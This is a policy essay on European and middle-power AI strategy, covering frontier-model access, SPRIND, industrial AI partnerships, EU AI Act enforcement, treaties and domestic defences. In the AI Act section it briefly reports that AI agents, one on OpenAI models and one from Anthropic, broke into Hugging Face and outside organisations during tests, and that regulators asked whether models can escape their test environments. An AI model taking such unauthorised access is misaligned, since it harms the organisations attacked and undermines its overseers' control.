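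Leicht accepts part of this. "For some applications, Chinese models will be an attractive back-up," he said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Even in *The Moonshot* he favours encouraging fast followers through ordinary economic policy, partly because firms can adapt such models using data they don't want to share. He mainly objects to a large joint project.

So the disagreement is largely about how much a fallback would cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call theirs "probably affordable" but give no budget. They note that private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $286 billion in the US, though the Chinese figure probably leaves out much of what large technology companies spend from their own funds. Chinese developers have done well with less money. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, their best models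 reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

This fits Leicht's theory quite well, since Fable 5 was on general sale and few people could use Mythos 5. But Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) points out that distillation leaves almost no trace, which makes it hard for governments to detect and stop, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. A European follower could therefore probably learn from whatever the labs sell widely, but it would struggle to match the models they hold back.

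### Germany's bet on a different kind of AI

Germany is funding an attempt to skip the current race rather than a moonshot or a fast follower. In *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, set out to create at least three European frontier labs working on new kinds of models. It chose ten teams in July 2026, three of them German. Each gets up to €3 million at first. Up to six will then receive another €8 million each, and up to three of those a further €15.5 million each, for a total of about €125 million. SPRIND (2026) says it will help the winners raise €1 billion each in autumn 2028.

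Leicht's moonshot would spend €125 million in less than half a day. Even the €3 billion that SPRIND hopes the winners will raise is less than 1% of the moonshot's budget. But the teams aren't trying to train a rival to Fable 5. To qualify, they had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. Some are working on AI for robots, others on models that learn continuously or analyse live measurements from machines. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, argues that copying what the leading labs did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind.

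Leicht doubts that a new approach would avoid the need for compute. More chips speed up the search for one, the big labs have already found several, and any that works will probably need large data centres too. Some investors are more hopeful. SPRIND notes that AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised more than a billion dollars at an early stage. Leicht regards such bets as a reasonable part of a broader strategy, and SPRIND's is cheap. It would do harm mainly if ministers in Berlin used it as a reason to delay securing access to existing models.

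The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends something in between. Countries would share the cost of pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model, and focus their research on areas where they don't need to match the scale of the largest labs. It also suggests specialising in reliable AI for industries that can't risk using unreliable systems. This would avoid much of the moonshot's cost, but it depends on those areas being important enough to bring the group to the frontier.

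### Putting imported AI to work

Leicht's preferred strategy is for middle powers to import frontier models and become very good at using them. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that the race still open to middle powers is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working administrations and industries that AI could transform.

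But adopting AI well doesn't guarantee that a country gets richer. One problem Leicht and Ball raise is that income may shift from wages to capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. If a German insurer replaces a thousand clerks with an American model, it saves money and may pay more corporate tax. But the state loses income tax and social contributions, and part of the saving goes to the American developer. So a country also needs something that the AI economy has to buy from it.

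Many Germans think they already have this in their factories. Germany's strategy now centres on industrial AI, meaning AI used in manufacturing, engineering and running machines. In February 2026 Deutsche Telekom opened the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre in Munich that should make German companies less dependent on American computing providers (DW, *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China*, 2026).

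In *Alliance Engine*, an essay from autumn 2026, Leicht still called industrial AI "the watchword of the world's most uninspiring AI strategies" but conceded that the idea had some merit. The fullest summary of the essay is by an opponent, Caffarra, and may leave out some of Leicht's qualifications. As she describes it, American labs would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply the data, expertise and factories. Governments would use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily cheat, and Europe would get a share of the growth. Caffarra also notes that Leicht concedes hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". In the spring, he had put more weight on offering compute in exchange for access.

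He had already given part of the reasoning in June, when he told 80,000 Hours that if a lab's model proposes a cancer drug, someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Labs also want industrial partners for their money and data. But other regions have factories too. The US has launched its Genesis Mission to strengthen its industry and science, while China is investing in everything from chips to automated plants, according to Fortune (2026). The labs will need Europe less if these efforts succeed.

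### Who would keep the profits

Caffarra, who has worked on competition cases, thinks the plan would repeat Europe's experience with American internet platforms. European companies built businesses on search engines and app stores and expected fair treatment, because a search engine needs websites and an app store needs apps. But there were two app stores and about two million apps, so the stores could set the terms. She thinks the same would happen inside factories. She also objects to the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant.

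Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, first argues that for a model to be useful, a factory would have to give it access to the company's processes, trade secrets, contracts, prices and correspondence. The model would probably run on an American hyperscaler's computers, and she sees no reason to trust a promise that the data will stay local.

Her main objection is about bargaining power. Both sides may gain when each does what it is best at, but the side that can more easily walk away gets the larger share. A manufacturer that has built its production around one model can't easily leave. She thinks a contract won't protect it for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

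Suppose a machine builder in Stuttgart saves €10 million a year with a lab's model, and a rival lab offers an equally good one at the same price. If switching to the rival costs €500,000, the first lab can't raise its price by much. But if the firm would have to rebuild its software and retest every production line, at a cost of €8 million, the first lab can demand up to €8 million more when the contract is renewed, and the firm might well pay it.

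Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in Silicon Continent that switching models will usually be cheap. They write that a company can send its requests to a different model by changing a setting, and that it keeps the data it uses to adapt a model. Business contracts usually forbid labs to train on that data. They also name machine tools as an industry in which labs will find it hard to profit from their customers' data. This is convincing for ordinary purchases of AI, but a joint venture that connects one model to every machine in a plant would be much harder to leave.

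In February Leicht recommended that countries pay for independent software that lets firms change models, which would reduce the danger. *Alliance Engine* seems to conflict with this advice, since Caffarra reports that the partnerships would be mutually exclusive. An exclusive deal in principle binds the lab too, but losing one partner would hurt a lab with fifty industrial partners less than losing its only model would hurt the machine builder.

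Caffarra wants Europe to build its own technology, including the computing infrastructure. She doesn't think this requires a European frontier model, because open-weight models have become much better and European firms already use them. Relying on open-weight models would cost far less than Leicht's moonshot. It would also weaken her claim that manufacturers have no alternative, at least for firms that design their systems so they can switch to an open model. But if Leicht is right that an exporter can lose customers over a small difference in quality, those firms would lose sales in exchange for their independence.

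Some countries may not need the same approach for every use. Brookings favours building capacity selectively, mainly for critical and regulated uses. A country might then run its power grid on systems it controls and let its advertising agencies use whichever models work best. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how a coalition could support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware by agreeing on common standards and pooling its purchases. Washington might respond by offering individual members better deals, and members might still want American frontier models for a few demanding tasks.

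## What European governments can do for AI safety

Foreign companies decide how to train and test the AI models Europe imports. Many AI safety advocates (researchers, funders and campaigners who worry about catastrophic harm from very advanced AI) want European governments to influence those decisions through laws and treaties. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that this mostly fails and damages the advocates' credibility. He thinks they would reduce more risk by helping their own countries cope with AI.

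### Why Leicht doubts that Europe can steer the labs

Leicht criticises a strategy based on the belief that the worst dangers arise when labs develop new models. Because the leading labs are in the US and China, advocates in Berlin or Ottawa who follow this strategy look for ways to influence those two countries. Leicht counts market rules as part of the strategy. The EU formally regulates only what companies offer in Europe, but a lab is unlikely to build a separate model for Europeans, so it may change the one it offers everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect.

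Leicht thinks the effect weakens as AI becomes more important. Rules from abroad work best when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians notice. He suggests the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded this way. But governments now treat AI as a strategic matter, and the US government closely watches who regulates American technology companies. If a European rule became a real burden, a lab could ask the US government for help, and Leicht expects Europe to give way. He doesn't think a Democratic president would welcome European regulation either.

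Leicht makes a partial exception for the EU AI Act's rules on the most capable models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with those rules, and he calls its safety chapter a very effective tool. But he is unsure how much the chapter adds to SB 53, California's transparency law for large AI developers, and doubts that the difference was worth the effort.

Leicht is more critical of a call for "red lines" at the UN and of proposals for an international ban on superintelligence, because he sees no way to make the US accept them. He credits the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest, in one paper, about what that would take. Under their plan, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the US. Leicht points out that each country would gain a lot by leaving the group, and that the plan could not be reversed once it started.

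### What the AI Act has changed so far

The AI Act is the best test of his claim about weak influence. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All providers must document their models and respect copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must also test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

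These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A lab with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. A lab also risks a fine just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

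The first cases arose before the powers took effect. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and it emerged that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, the Act's co-rapporteur in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

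On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early September the requests had gone to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the July incidents, but the Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Among other things, the Commission wants to know whether labs run their models in environments the models can't escape.

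The Act has made foreign labs answer questions they might otherwise have ignored. Most of the large ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed the Code of Practice, though Meta has not. But these are changes in paperwork, and the published accounts of the first four months describe no fine, no forced change to a model and no product withheld from Europe because of these rules. Leicht predicted that enforcement would fail once it became burdensome, and the Commission has not yet asked for anything very burdensome.

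The Act may also be weakest on testing, where safety advocates need it most. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing, and both July incidents happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate the models labs sell but has little say over the experiments that come before. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that the labs still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She would have them disclose these choices in a public register of categories, without telling them what to choose.

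The Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 working on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants the EU to use its powers early, would focus these staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

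Leicht is right that American pressure is real. When Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. But Brussels had announced the fine despite the risk of such a reaction.

### How much a large market is worth

Supporters of the Act can argue that the EU's rich market gives it leverage even without a frontier lab. A company that wants European customers has to accept European conditions, and fines based on worldwide turnover are large enough to matter.

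Leicht would probably reply with his argument in *Cut Off* that a shortage of compute leaves market power "strongly diminished". He makes this point about access to models and doesn't apply it to the AI Act, but it applies there too. Suppose a lab earns €5 billion a year in the EU. If it has chips to spare, leaving Europe would cost it most of that revenue. If chips are scarce and customers elsewhere would pay €4.5 billion for the same capacity, leaving would cost only €500 million, and the lab would leave rather than obey a rule that costs more than that.

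Even then, the EU could insist on any requirement that would cost a lab less than leaving the European market. Incident reports, documentation and inspections probably cost a frontier lab far less than €500 million a year, while a rule that delayed each new model by six months might cost more. This suggests that Europe can get information from the labs quite easily but would struggle to slow them down. Getting information is more useful than Leicht allows, because a government that prepares for AI accidents needs to hear about them.

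### Treaties, summits and the Paris Call

Leicht doubted treaties before he began criticizing the safety advocates. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), he argued that countries would not agree on binding rules before advanced AI had caused serious trouble. In his view, the US can regulate its own labs without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI policy. Inspectors would need access to models and training methods that both superpowers want to keep secret. Governments also change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. His example is the AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal issue and almost failed when heads of government took an interest.

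He instead expected agreements to be narrow and to come out of crises. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race only once Britain could no longer afford it. Another is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had Chinese and Russian support, but didn't last. He therefore advised experts to draft short proposals in advance, which leaders could adopt in parts at a crisis meeting. Governments in countries that often mediate, such as Germany and Switzerland, would have to understand AI before that meeting. Chatham House has similarly concluded that durable rules may emerge only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

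By 2026 he was putting more weight on national strategy than on preparing treaties. In *What AI Summits Are For*, published just before the February summit in Delhi, he judged summits by whether they help governments understand AI, make deals to import it and plan how to use it. Delhi disappointed him even by this standard. In *The Delhi Gap*, he described a large trade show where almost nobody except the AI companies and the American delegation discussed frontier AI. The summit's declaration didn't mention frontier AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

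Leicht concluded that general essays about middle powers were no longer enough and that the work had to become specific to each country. He suggested starting with South Korea, Japan and Canada, and did not name a European country.

Readers can check his scepticism against two appeals from November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

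The Paris Call is close to what Leicht's theory predicts, since the two superpowers stayed away and the promises are vague. But it also shows that middle powers can get some commitments from American labs without the American government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) sees room for more, because the US endorsed the Delhi declaration and so may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global rules. Shared alerts would also help with the crisis diplomacy that Leicht expects. The UN appeal is only a request so far, and governments have until November 2027 to show that his theory is wrong.

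### Whether asking for global rules backfires

Leicht also thinks the advocates' strategy does harm. In the US, their opponents accuse them of importing European ideas. In Europe, the advocates ask governments to use scarce influence over Washington on rules that benefit the whole world, when those governments want to put their own interests first. He says many advocates were also reluctant to support new European data centres because they feared the centres might create another competitor in the AI race. Ministries that remember this may not consult them on AI strategy.

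This part of the argument rests mainly on his experience of policy circles. He cites no official who stopped listening for this reason, and he concedes that Americans don't yet see the movement as an attempt to regulate them behind voters' backs. He also argues that advocates must choose because they have limited people and money. That is reasonable for a small think tank, but the EU as a whole hasn't had to choose. The Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July 2026 and began to enforce the AI Act a few weeks later.

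Leicht suggests that governments that can't regulate the models will have to pay for defences instead. But regulation can improve those defences. If OpenAI has to tell Brussels how its agent got into Hugging Face, European security agencies can look for the same weakness elsewhere.

*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a Canadian's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the essay and welcomed it. The Canadian had previously seen hardly any way to contribute except by getting a job at an American organisation. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, replied that national interest and global safety are "not separable", because a Nigerian official who understands how AI can fail protects Nigerians better and has more to offer in negotiations at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

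Another objection in that discussion is that many countries have no say in AI governance to shift away from. Leicht's advice assumes that a country has some influence it is currently wasting and a safety movement that can change course. That describes Germany or France much better than Nigeria, which would have to train its first experts either way. But the objection also weakens his case in Europe, because Germany and France do have a say, through the AI Act, and would lose something by giving it up.

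### Preparing for AI at home

Leicht thinks preparation matters even if middle powers never influence a frontier lab. They may lose jobs and revenue because of AI, and criminals may target their citizens first because the people are rich and the governments unprepared. A government that feels desperate might also start a conflict or block the supply of chips, which would make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.

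Cyber defence is the most urgent task. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can create ways to exploit flaws within minutes or hours. Defenders need the same tools. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

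Leicht recommends defending against biological attacks by building resilience and screening protein manufacturing, so that a criminal with a capable model still can't easily obtain the material for a weapon. He hopes Europe's rearmament will fund some of this defensive technology. He also expects these defenses to keep models available, since labs and governments have less reason to restrict a dangerous ability when the world is prepared for it. One country can't achieve this alone, because an attacker can order from a country without screening, and a pathogen can cross borders.

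Better security at data centres would improve both safety and access to the best AI models. A lab is more likely to run its best model in Frankfurt if it trusts the site to keep thieves from copying the model.

Leicht says less about safety inside public services, although he wants governments to be among the first to use AI well. Before a benefits office lets an AI agent handle claims, someone has to test how often it makes mistakes and whether a manipulated document can make it give wrong results. The office also needs a plan for when the model is switched off. A government can do all this without influence over the lab that built the model, but it needs staff who can test models.

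Germany was short of such people two years ago. In October 2024, Privitera and Leicht (2024) wrote in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities and recruiting top technical talent, and that Germany showed far too little of this determination. Both worked at the KIRA Center, an independent think tank for AI policy. Germany created a federal ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation in May 2025, and its Federal Network Agency has opened a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act. These help with administration and compliance, but neither can replace a team that can examine a frontier model. Even a small team could make a difference, since 40 specialists in Berlin would outnumber the AI Office's entire safety team.
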